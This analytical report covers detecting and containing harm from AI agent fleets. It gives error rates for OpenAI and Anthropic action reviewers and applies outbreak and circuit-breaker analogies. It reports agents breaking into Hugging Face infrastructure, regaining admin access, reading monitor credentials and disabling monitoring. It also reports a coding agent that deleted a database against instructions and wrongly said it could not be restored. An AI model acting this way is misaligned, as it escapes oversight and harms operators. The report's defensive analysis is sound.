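Deleting a poisoned entry from shared memory isn't enough, because it doesn't undo the harm from agents that have already read it. Suppose 100 agents would eventually read the entry, and 80 have read it when the operator deletes it. Deletion alone leaves 80% of the harm. If logs identify 60 of the 80 readers, and resetting them and checking their work undoes 90% of the harm each has caused, the remaining harm is 0.8 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.9), or 26%. This assumes that no reader has saved a copy elsewhere, since a leftover copy can restart the spread, as one did in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

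Undoing an agent's changes becomes more disruptive the longer the operator waits. If an agent corrupts a sales database at noon and the operator restores the noon backup at 12:10, the business loses ten minutes of genuine orders. If the operator notices only the next day, restoring that backup would erase a full day of orders, so staff have to separate good changes from bad ones by hand. Rollback is least disruptive when the operator keeps frequent backups and a log that links each change to an agent.

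A correction can also leave the source of the harm unchanged. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports that fact-checks had no detectable effect on how much misleading content the corrected users went on to post. An agent that still has the same model, task and access may likewise repeat an action soon after someone reverses it.

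### The clean-up after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's clean-up after the July incident shows how hard it is to know what a correction has missed. In the first hours of 20 July, according to OpenAI, responders disabled 311 repositories, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down six programs that agents had started. The repositories were storage areas on OpenAI's own package server that agents had used for their message board. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how much there was to find, so we can't tell from these counts what share of it the responders reached.

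On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed a shared credential from new jobs, and blocked the routes it knew agents had used. The repair looked successful at first, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, but agents found another way out two days later. A test on the day of the repair would have confirmed that the old routes were closed without revealing that others were still open.

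On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage about a week before and used it to regain administrator access. A week-old social media post would have almost no further effect, but leftover material stays usable until someone removes it or makes it worthless, so a late clean-up can still prevent most of the possible harm. The same is true of stolen or wrongly issued access, such as the access tokens that agents obtained on 9 July, which were valid for a year.

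Deleting the board did not remove what the main model in the attack had learned about such boards in training. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that model's family and had locked away the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). On 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, so the list behind the 23 July announcement had been incomplete.

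Besides removing the agents, Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also checked its public models, datasets and published software and found no sign of tampering. An agent had proposed a change to the company's private source code, but nobody had merged it into the product, so Hugging Face only had to close the proposal and delete the draft.

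The copied source code and data were harder to correct. Agents had placed some of the private data in public repositories. Deleting those public copies prevents new downloads, but it can't retrieve copies that outsiders have already made. OpenAI can delete whatever its agents brought back to its own machines, provided that it finds every copy. The best repair for a stolen password is to replace it, which makes every copy useless. Source code and personal records have no such remedy, so even perfect correction reach would leave most of that harm in place.

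Notifying third parties had mixed value. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, so the message came too late to protect those, but it helped identify the attacker. Hugging Face had also advised its users on 16 July to replace their access tokens. That advice helped only if users followed it, and neither company has said how many did. When a correction relies on others, the operator should count completed actions rather than messages sent.

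Two independent searches can help estimate how much a clean-up has missed. Suppose one team finds 40 leftover items, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30 items, so it probably found about 80% of all the leftover items. Its 40 items then imply a total of about 50, of which the two teams together have found 46. The estimate is too low if both teams use the same tools and overlook the same hiding places, so the second team should search in a different way.

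## Choosing where to intervene: before the action, during the run, or after it

Cleaning up is the slowest of six ways to intervene against a harmful agent. Here they are from fastest to slowest:

| Intervention | Delay it tolerates | Cost of a mistake | Harm it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an action before it runs | none, since the check must finish first | a short wait and another attempt | a single irreversible action |
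| Slow the agents down | some, if it starts well before the harm budget runs out | every task takes longer | steady or spreading harm, while the evidence is weak |
| Pause one run | until that run has used up the harm budget | idle time | steady harm from one agent |
| Cut the links between agents | a few doubling times at most | agents lose shared tools and each other's results | spread through known channels |
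| Stop the whole fleet | a few doubling times at most | all work stops, and some is lost | spread through unknown channels |
| Repair afterwards | days or longer, if the damage is traceable | good changes undone along with bad ones | reversible harm |

Slowing agents down gives overseers more time to decide what to do. If every step takes four times as long, a harm that doubled every 30 minutes doubles every two hours, so during an hour of investigation it grows by about 40% instead of quadrupling. Slowing also lowers R if sessions end after a fixed time, because each agent makes fewer handoffs, but not if they end after a fixed number of steps.

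Pausing an agent preserves its work, so a mistaken pause usually does little harm. But pausing halfway through a delicate operation, such as moving a database, can leave the system broken. Operators need to decide beforehand where an agent can safely stop.

Cutting links works only if the operator knows all of them, as OpenAI learned when its agents built a second message board. Stopping the fleet doesn't require knowing the links, but stopping it unnecessarily does more damage than any other mistake in the table.

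An intervention needs less evidence when making it by mistake costs little. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if the chance that it is right exceeds C / (C + H), where C is the cost of a mistaken intervention and H is the harm that a correct one averts. If pausing one run by mistake costs $5 and a correct pause averts $2,000 of damage, a 0.25% chance is enough. If stopping the whole fleet by mistake costs $40,000 and stopping a real outbreak averts $200,000, the chance has to be at least about 17%. So if an alarm has a 5% chance of being right, the operator should immediately pause the run that triggered it and let the others continue while someone investigates. Finding a second affected agent might then justify stopping the whole fleet.

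### A deletion that no later alarm could prevent

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts at the time, the agent deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to change nothing. Only a check before the command ran could have prevented the deletion. Lemkin's instruction was not such a check, because nothing enforced it.

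The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Repair can help whenever a usable backup survives, though the following April an agent at PocketOS deleted the backups too, in a single call. Replit responded to Lemkin's incident by separating development databases from production ones, which protects the data even if a monitor misses the command.

### Auto-review in Codex

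OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in an approved folder and run local commands. Anything beyond that needs approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes how a second agent can make these decisions instead of the user. The reviewer sees the conversation, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action proposed, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. When the reviewer refuses, the main agent gets the reason and must find a safer way or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the main agent's turn.

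Most actions never reach the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7. Codex found another way after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

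In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent goes further than its user wanted, and 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions. The second figure covers only three kinds of attack, and including others, such as destructive deletions, lowers it to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. They also warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that a model hiding its intentions could act within the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

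### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar feature called auto mode. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of checks. Reading and searching files needs no review, and neither does editing files in the project folder, since the user can undo those edits. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action.

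The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for each:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 tested) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (52 tested) | 6.6% | 17% |
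| Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 tested) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has blocked, so it reduces false alarms but also lets more harmful actions through. In 10,000 ordinary actions, it cuts wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

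When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets another attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the product goes back to asking the user. If each wrongful block ended the run instead, even a 0.4% error rate would give a run with 100 checked actions a 33% chance of being stopped by mistake.

Runs with no user present are a weak point. The original design ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's documentation from September 2026, instead describes a rule that stops the blocked action but lets the agent keep working. The agent can therefore keep looking for a way around the block until something else stops it.

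Anthropic and OpenAI differ on what the checker should read. Anthropic removes tool outputs and the agent's messages so that neither planted text nor the agent's justifications can influence the decision. OpenAI includes tool outputs, which give the checker more context but also expose it to planted text. The published error rates don't show which approach is better, because the companies used different test cases.

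Neither product is mainly a defence against spread. Auto mode's classifier checks a task before one agent delegates it to another and can block the delegation, but when the second agent returns its results, the classifier can only attach a warning. By default, auto mode also allows messages between agents in the same session. A harmful plan could spread through those messages, and the classifier could block it only when an agent tried to carry it out.

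### Delay and computing cost

Neither company has published how long its checks take. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions only a "small impact" on cost and delay, and OpenAI says it tracks the added delay. Research systems give some idea of the range. The guard model in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds per check, or 7% of total task time. The one in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own work. *AgentBouncer* (2026) used a model to judge an average of 7.8 risky system calls per coding task, which lengthened the task from 60 to 108 seconds and raised its cost by 38%.

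Fixed rules are much faster than language-model judges. *StateMirror* (2026) compares each command with the actual state of the files and takes a median of 1.5 milliseconds, whereas the judges in the same test took 14.5 to 17.7 seconds. But it checks only for commands based on things that don't exist, such as a missing file, so it would allow a valid command to delete the wrong database.

Combining cheap and expensive checks keeps the average delay low:

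average delay = time for the cheap check + share escalated × time for the expensive check

If the fast check takes half a second, the slow one takes ten, and 8.5% of actions go on to the slow one, checking takes an average of 1.35 seconds per action. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) needed a model's judgement for only 3.1% of actions, which reduced the added time per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07. Running a light check first also reduces computation. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic used this method to cut the computing overhead of a separate system that checks what its models write from 23% to about 1%.

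These delays are short compared with the minutes or hours that people take to respond to an alarm. They also slow down the agent without giving harm more time to spread, so they are worth accepting for any action that can't be undone.

### Would auto-review have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

After the July incident, OpenAI ran auto-review on a set of the runs involved. In these preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs, the exact share of dangerous actions flagged, or how many harmless actions the reviewer would have refused.

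A reviewer that flags most dangerous actions may be enough to stop one agent, but it is less likely to stop hundreds of agents that share what works. Suppose the reviewer refuses each dangerous action 90.3% of the time, independently, and each agent has to stop after three refusals in a row. About 26% of agents would get at least one of their first three attempts through. Among 700 agents, that would be about 185, and a single success posted on a message board could help all the others. Real decisions wouldn't be independent, so the successes would cluster in the kinds of action the reviewer misjudges.

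An operator should therefore count refusals across the whole fleet. If ten agents each receive two refusals for the same forbidden connection, none of them reaches the limit of three, but the twenty refusals together are strong evidence of a common problem.

The result also depends on which actions would have reached the reviewer. Auto-review skips actions the sandbox allows, and OpenAI had given its agents credentials for the server where they built their first message board. If the replay included actions that a real sandbox would have allowed, it overstates the protection. Changing the agents' instructions and tools may have mattered more. With the instructions and tools OpenAI uses in its products, the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100.

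A checker is also useless if the agent can turn it off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its review process in October, after agents on two internal tasks found ways to disrupt monitoring and nothing automatically stopped either run.

### Which agents to watch most closely

Checking every agent equally wastes effort on harmless ones. In September 2025 Partnership on AI proposed three criteria for how much real-time monitoring an agent needs:

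- **Stakes:** how serious a failure could be. Handling financial data or changing critical code is high-stakes, while scheduling meetings is low-stakes.
- **Reversibility:** how easily someone can undo an action. Payments, deletions and sent messages are irreversible, while work in a test environment is usually reversible.
- **Affordances:** what the agent's design lets it do. An agent with lasting memory that chooses its own tools needs closer watching than one that follows a fixed procedure.

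An agent that writes product descriptions might need only occasional checks after it acts. One that issues refunds needs a check before each payment, but may not need one before its other actions. A research agent that runs code and keeps its memory between sessions needs a monitor that follows its work across many steps, because each step may look harmless on its own.

None of the three criteria measures how fast a harm grows. Partnership on AI warns that failures can cascade when agents have more affordances, but its examples could mislead an operator about how harm spreads. It lists sandboxed work as reversible, although the attack on Hugging Face started in a sandbox. Scheduling is among its low-stakes examples, yet the assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* passed on a harmful instruction through ordinary shared documents. An operator should also assess the harm's expected doubling time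 and whether the agent can write anything that other agents read.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies should choose what to monitor based on risk, rather than on engineering budgets as they do now. They cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage has grown because Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Restricting that access limits the damage from failures that every monitor misses.

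### Where to put a limited number of monitors

The best places for a few monitors depend on what the operator wants to minimise. *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks* (Leskovec, Krause and colleagues, 2007) studied where to put sensors in a water supply to detect contamination, and which blogs to read to catch news early. It scored each placement by the share of outbreaks detected, the time to detection, and the population affected before detection. In the water network, sensors placed to detect the most outbreaks were spread out evenly, while those placed to protect people were concentrated in populous areas.

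The same choice arises with agents. In a hypothetical example, an undetected incident lasts ten hours and affects 100 agents. A monitor on the internet gateway detects every incident, but only after six hours, when 60 agents have been affected. A monitor on a shared message server detects 70% of incidents after one hour, when five agents have been affected.

| Monitors | Incidents caught | Average time to detection | Average agents affected |
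|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 hours | 100 |
| Gateway | 100% | 6 hours | 60 |
| Message server | 70% | 3.7 hours | 33.5 |
| Both | 100% | 2.5 hours | 21.5 |

The message server is the better choice for limiting spread, even though it misses three incidents in ten, more than the gateway does.

The table also shows diminishing returns. The gateway monitor spares 40 agents on average if it is the only one, but just 12 if the message server already has a monitor. Leskovec and colleagues proved that all three of their scores have this property, which makes it reliable to start with the best single location and keep adding the one that helps most. If every monitor costs the same, this method always does at least 63% as well as the best possible placement. When costs differ, Leskovec and colleagues also consider the benefit per unit of cost, because one busy location can cost as much to watch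 as several quiet ones.

Unlike contaminated water, however, agents may avoid sensors by moving to a channel that nobody watches. A placement based on past incidents can then quickly lose its value, so operators should include new channels in the scenarios they test.

### Automatic stops in stock markets

Stock exchanges have used automatic stops for decades, because trading programs can lose money faster than people can react. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new system activated by accident. Knight's system made more than 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

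If the loss built up evenly, it grew by about $10 million a minute, and stopping the system after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $51 million. Even a crude rule could have worked, such as stopping whenever the system had traded far more shares than customers had ordered. Agents could have similar limits on how many records they delete or machines they contact in an hour, which can be enforced without judging what the agent intends.

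Knight also had a warning before trading began. Its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff then misdiagnosed the problem and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too. Stopping the system would have been safer than this fast repair because it didn't require a diagnosis.

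US exchanges now combine blocks with pauses. Since 2013 they have set a price band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes and blocked trades outside it. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Separate rules pause the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% or 13%, and close it for the day after a fall of 20%.

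The evidence on whether pauses help is mixed. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an automatic rule paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. Staff of the SEC and the US futures regulator found that the future's price steadied when trading resumed and soon started to recover. But this was a single event with no comparison case, and many individual stocks kept falling after the pause.

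Pausing one thing can also disrupt others that depend on it. On 24 August 2015, trading paused 1,278 times across 471 US stocks and funds. When trading in a fund's holdings stopped, it became harder to tell what the fund was worth. Similarly, pausing an agent that others depend on could cause failures elsewhere, which monitors might mistake for more harm.

A pause can speed up what it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within minutes of the 5% pause ending, and regulators then suspended the rule. A likely reason is that investors hurried to sell before they lost the chance. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this behaviour. In the model, prices become more volatile as they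 approach the limit and are more likely to reach it.

Agents that know a stop is coming might also hurry, or they might hold back. The attacker in Singh's test of a banking agent knew the monitor's threshold and stayed just below it. Both possibilities give operators a reason to keep the exact thresholds from the agents. The comparison with markets is weaker on recovery, because a market pause gives buyers time to come back, while a paused agent stays just as harmful until someone intervenes.

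### Can people decide fast enough?

One objection to human oversight is that people can't make decisions as fast as machines. Reviewing the 720 requests in OpenAI's example would take six hours at 30 seconds each. People who approve such requests all day also stop reading them carefully.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

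Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have made almost no difference, because the testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 89.6%. The testers might have been more careful, though, if they had been working on their own projects with their own data at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

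Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some of those rejections surely concern design rather than safety, but the difference still suggests asking people about a few important choices instead of every command. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions.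 Experienced users gave it more freedom but didn't intervene much more often.

The usual reply to the objection is that people can set rules beforehand and review the stops afterwards, but this works only if the rules are good, and users often write loose ones to avoid interruptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for shell commands, and many of these permissions let the agent run almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these permissions. Companies can also set rules centrally, so one careful decision can replace thousands made in a hurry. But a rule covers only what its author foresaw, which is why Srikumar and Nguyen want monitoring as well as restrictions.

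People can review refused actions afterwards when there are few of them. In OpenAI's example, only three of 10,000 actions needed the user's attention. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more attempt without loosening the rule. The reviewer should also see a random sample of the actions that went ahead, because harmful actions that the checker missed won't appear in a list of refusals.

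For harms that no rule anticipates, the most important factor is whether the agent keeps running while a person decides what to do. If it does, a harm that doubles every 30 minutes grows by a factor of 2.5 during a 40-minute decision. If the alarm automatically pauses the agents involved, the person can spend the same 40 minutes investigating and the only loss is the agents' idle time, provided that the pause covers every agent spreading the harm.

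## Writing the requirements and testing them

An automatic pause or a person's decision protects an operator only if it takes effect in time, so the operator needs time limits that an outsider could check. Public health agencies already use a target of this kind, and researchers have tested it on real outbreaks.

### The 7-1-7 target

The 7-1-7 target gives a country 7 days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, 1 day to notify the public health authorities, and 7 days to complete a set of early response actions. The health organization Resolve to Save Lives and its partners proposed it in 2021. Each period has a defined start and end. For a disease that is new to an area, for example, the first period starts on the day the first known patient's symptoms began, which investigators usually have to work out later.

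Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda:

| Stage | Target | Events that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 54% |
| Notification | 1 day | 71% |
| Early response | 7 days | 49% |
| All three | | 27% |

Only about a quarter of the events met the whole target, even though about half or more met each part of it. A country that published only the results for each stage would look much better prepared than it was. The separate figures are still useful for finding the cause of a delay. Most obstacles to detection were in clinics and hospitals, while notification and response were most often delayed in district or state health offices.

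Agent operators can copy the target's three clocks but not its time limits. The limits are the same for every disease, which makes countries easy to compare but does not account for how fast each disease spreads. The last clock also stops when the early response is complete, even though the disease may still be spreading.

### OpenAI's rules

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that safeguards need to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Its earlier monitoring of internal coding agents was slower than that. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that under the system OpenAI described in March 2026, a model reviewed each session within about 30 minutes of its end. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of a ten-hour session, the action might go unreviewed for ten and a half hours. That is long enough for more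 than eight doublings at 75 minutes each, the slower of the two doubling times estimated for the July message board.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system that replaced it in August. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

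This is a large improvement, because monitoring no longer has to wait for the session to end. It also changes what responders have to prove. On 27 June they let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would need to show that the alert was false, and it wasn't. (The rule might not have applied, though, since that alert came from a network security tool and concerned only a port sweep.)

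The rule would also have helped on 19 July, when agents read OpenAI's secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. The rule allows an hour for notification and decision, and pausing every run involved within that hour would have kept the agents from reading the secrets.

A harm that doubles every 31 to 75 minutes grows by a factor of 1.7 to 3.8 during that hour. The total delay is longer, because the hour starts only when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, which may be long after the first harmful action, and ends with a decision to pause, which someone still has to carry out.

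A case that OpenAI disclosed in September shows how long that last part can take. An agent had used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. Pistillo and colleagues recount that the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to kill the run. Almost 90% of the delay came after the review began. A harm that doubled every 31 to 75 minutes would have grown to between 5 and 43 times its original size in that time.

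The rule also depends on someone answering the page. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end evaluations automatically if staff didn't respond, as well as tools to halt all evaluations of a given type at once. Automatic stopping is possible, since OpenAI offers a monitor for customers' agents that can stop a conversation by itself.

The August rules apply to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. They also cover any tool use by Astra, a more capable model. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

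### What other laboratories publish

Anthropic publishes a much longer time for human review, one of its oversight channels. According to its August risk report, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, these reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. A week is acceptable for finding patterns of misbehaviour or a slow campaign of sabotage, but it is far too long to contain harm that spreads. For urgent cases, the company relies on other safeguards, including classifiers that block actions before they run.

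The volume of flags explains part of the wait. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Automated filters narrow these down, and people read about 50 a week. Pistillo and colleagues note that an incident producing 5,000 flags would take years to clear at that rate. Reviewers would presumably speed up in an emergency, but nobody has shown by how much.

Companies are hard to compare because each chooses what to disclose and how to measure it. For example, "reviewed within a week" and "notified within 30 minutes" count from different events. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies separately report the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the start of the review, and from there to the fix. These periods closely match detection, decision and execution, except that the second ends when the review starts, before a decision is made.

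### Legal deadlines

The main laws on AI incidents set deadlines for telling the authorities:

| Rule | Clock starts when the company | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
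| California's SB 53 | discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours |

None of these deadlines limits how long a harm may continue. The Hugging Face intrusion ended on 13 July, and OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July. A 72-hour deadline starting then would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August, so whichever of these laws applied, complying with it could not have shortened the intrusion.

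The reporting deadlines also start running only when the company learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets a later deadline. This is reasonable for a reporting duty, because nobody can report what they don't know, but it makes the deadlines useless as a measure of oversight.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate a serious incident without delay and take corrective action, but it sets no number of hours. Providers must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the cause. An operator can satisfy both duties by pausing agents and saving their logs before wiping anything. Most of the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also argues that the Act relies too heavily on reports made before a product reaches the market, which can't show how agents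 behave later.

SB 53 offers a way to make a time limit binding. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they respond to critical incidents. A developer that wrote a 90-minute containment limit into its framework would have a legal duty to meet it. OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, promises to investigate and contain incidents and to report them "within the required deadlines", but it sets no deadline for containment.

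Pistillo and colleagues cite two bills before the US Congress that would go further, giving a cabinet secretary emergency powers over dangerous AI systems. Such powers might stop a company that refuses to act, but a government order would probably come much too late for a harm that doubles every hour. Neither the California nor the New York law covers a firm that only uses agents built on other companies' models, so most operators will have to set their own limits.

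### A list of requirements

An operator could put these requirements in a contract or an internal policy:

1. The clock starts at the first harmful or unauthorised action, as the logs later show it, and stops at containment. If the logs leave the start uncertain, the earliest plausible time counts.
2. Each kind of harm has its own limit on total delay. Irreversible actions need approval before they run.
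3. Detection, decision and execution each have a share of that limit and a person responsible for meeting it.
4. At least 95% of incidents meet the limit on total delay. An incident that nobody detects counts as late.
5. The monitor catches at least a stated share of test incidents of every type. The operator also reports how much agent activity no monitor sees.
6. If nobody decides in time, the agents involved pause automatically. They restart only when a named person approves it.
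7. On every shift, a named person can stop any run, or the whole fleet, without asking anyone else.
8. Agents cannot alter or switch off the monitor, its logs or the stop control. If the monitor goes silent, the agents pause.
9. The operator checks for at least three days that a contained harm has not returned.

The fourth requirement uses a percentile because an average can hide the worst cases. Guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommend designing monitoring to minimise the mean time to detection. Suppose an operator contains nine incidents in 10 minutes each and a tenth in 10 hours. The mean of 69 minutes would meet a 90-minute limit on the average, even though the tenth incident may have reached every agent.

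The percentile also has to apply to the total time for all three stages. If each stage meets its own limit 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three do so together only 86% of the time. The total can still be within its limit when one stage is slow, if the other two are fast enough to make up for it.

A coverage figure should state which traffic it is a percentage of. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI had reported leaving less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored, yet its reasoning monitors did not run on the tests behind the July attack. The reported figure was for internal coding agents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which the unmonitored share is concentrated in custom and local set-ups. A small gap can therefore contain much of the risk, so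 the operator should list the types of work it leaves unmonitored as well as their share of the total.

The sixth requirement limits the damage from a slow decision, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests how to make the decision faster. An alert should state the outcome at stake, include a question that the reviewer can answer in one line, list the options, recommend one, and explain why the system can't decide alone. A responder who receives only a link to a million-token transcript could spend the whole time limit reading.

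Clear authority to stop work matters because even a reviewer who reads quickly may hesitate to halt something expensive. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart after an incident.

Agents have already behaved in ways that justify the eighth requirement. In July they read credentials for the security tool that had just raised an alert about them. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a later disclosure by OpenAI that agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled. The simplest protection is to keep the monitor and its logs on systems the agents have no credentials for.

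### An example with 500 agents

Suppose a firm runs 500 agents that handle orders and refunds. They work around the clock in sessions of up to four hours and share a workspace where they leave each other files and notes. The firm wants to know how fast it must react if one agent picks up a harmful instruction and passes it on. (All the numbers here are invented.)

It starts by measuring the spread in a copy of the workspace, where staff plant a harmless instruction to add a code word to every note. In the fastest of several trials, the number of agents using the code word rises from 4 to 32 in 126 minutes. That is three doublings, so the doubling time is 42 minutes. In the logs, each affected agent passes the instruction to about one new agent an hour.

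Next, the firm sets a harm budget of 20 agents, because its security team can inspect and reset that many in one shift. Starting from one affected agent, the average number affected reaches 20 after about three hours. But spread varies by chance, and an operator who took three hours to contain the harm would exceed the budget about 36% of the time. Containing it within two hours reduces that risk to 5%. The firm chooses a limit of 90 minutes, which reduces the risk to less than 1%. If the trials underestimated the speed and the harm doubles every 30 minutes, the risk at 90 minutes is still only 7%.

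This limit works only if the firm can stop the spread everywhere at once. If it had to stop agents individually and its monitor caught 90% of them, the spread would die out only if the firm stopped each caught agent within 40 minutes of the agent being affected. The firm therefore builds a switch that freezes the whole workspace, so no agent can read from it or write to it. It also confirms that the agents have no other way to exchange messages.

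It then divides the 90 minutes:

| Stage | Time allowed | Time since onset | Average number of agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 2.3 |
| Decision | 25 minutes | 75 minutes | 3.4 |
| Execution | 15 minutes | 90 minutes | 4.4 |

Detection gets the most time because the first harmful note may look innocent. The monitor reads new notes every 10 minutes and needs up to 5 minutes to judge them, so it has at least four chances to raise the alarm within the 50 minutes allowed for detection. Freezing the workspace takes a minute or two. The rest of the execution time is for pausing the affected agents and checking that they have left nothing running in the background.

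If the firm copied OpenAI's two half-hour periods, they would take up 60 of the 90 minutes, leaving 30 for everything before the activity surfaced and everything after the decision.

The firm can contain the harm sooner by freezing the workspace as soon as a severe alarm sounds and letting the responder decide afterwards whether to lift the freeze. Containment then takes at most 65 minutes, by which time an average of 2.9 agents are affected instead of 4.4. If severe false alarms occur twice a week and each keeps the agents idle for 25 minutes, the fleet loses 0.5% of its working time, which is worth accepting to avoid waiting for the responder's decision.

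Other harms need their own limits. Refunds above a certain size and deletions go through a check before they run. An agent that leaks 200 customer records an hour would take five hours to use up a budget of 1,000 records. If the leak spreads with the harmful instruction, the budget would run out in 108 minutes on average, so the 90-minute limit covers that case too.

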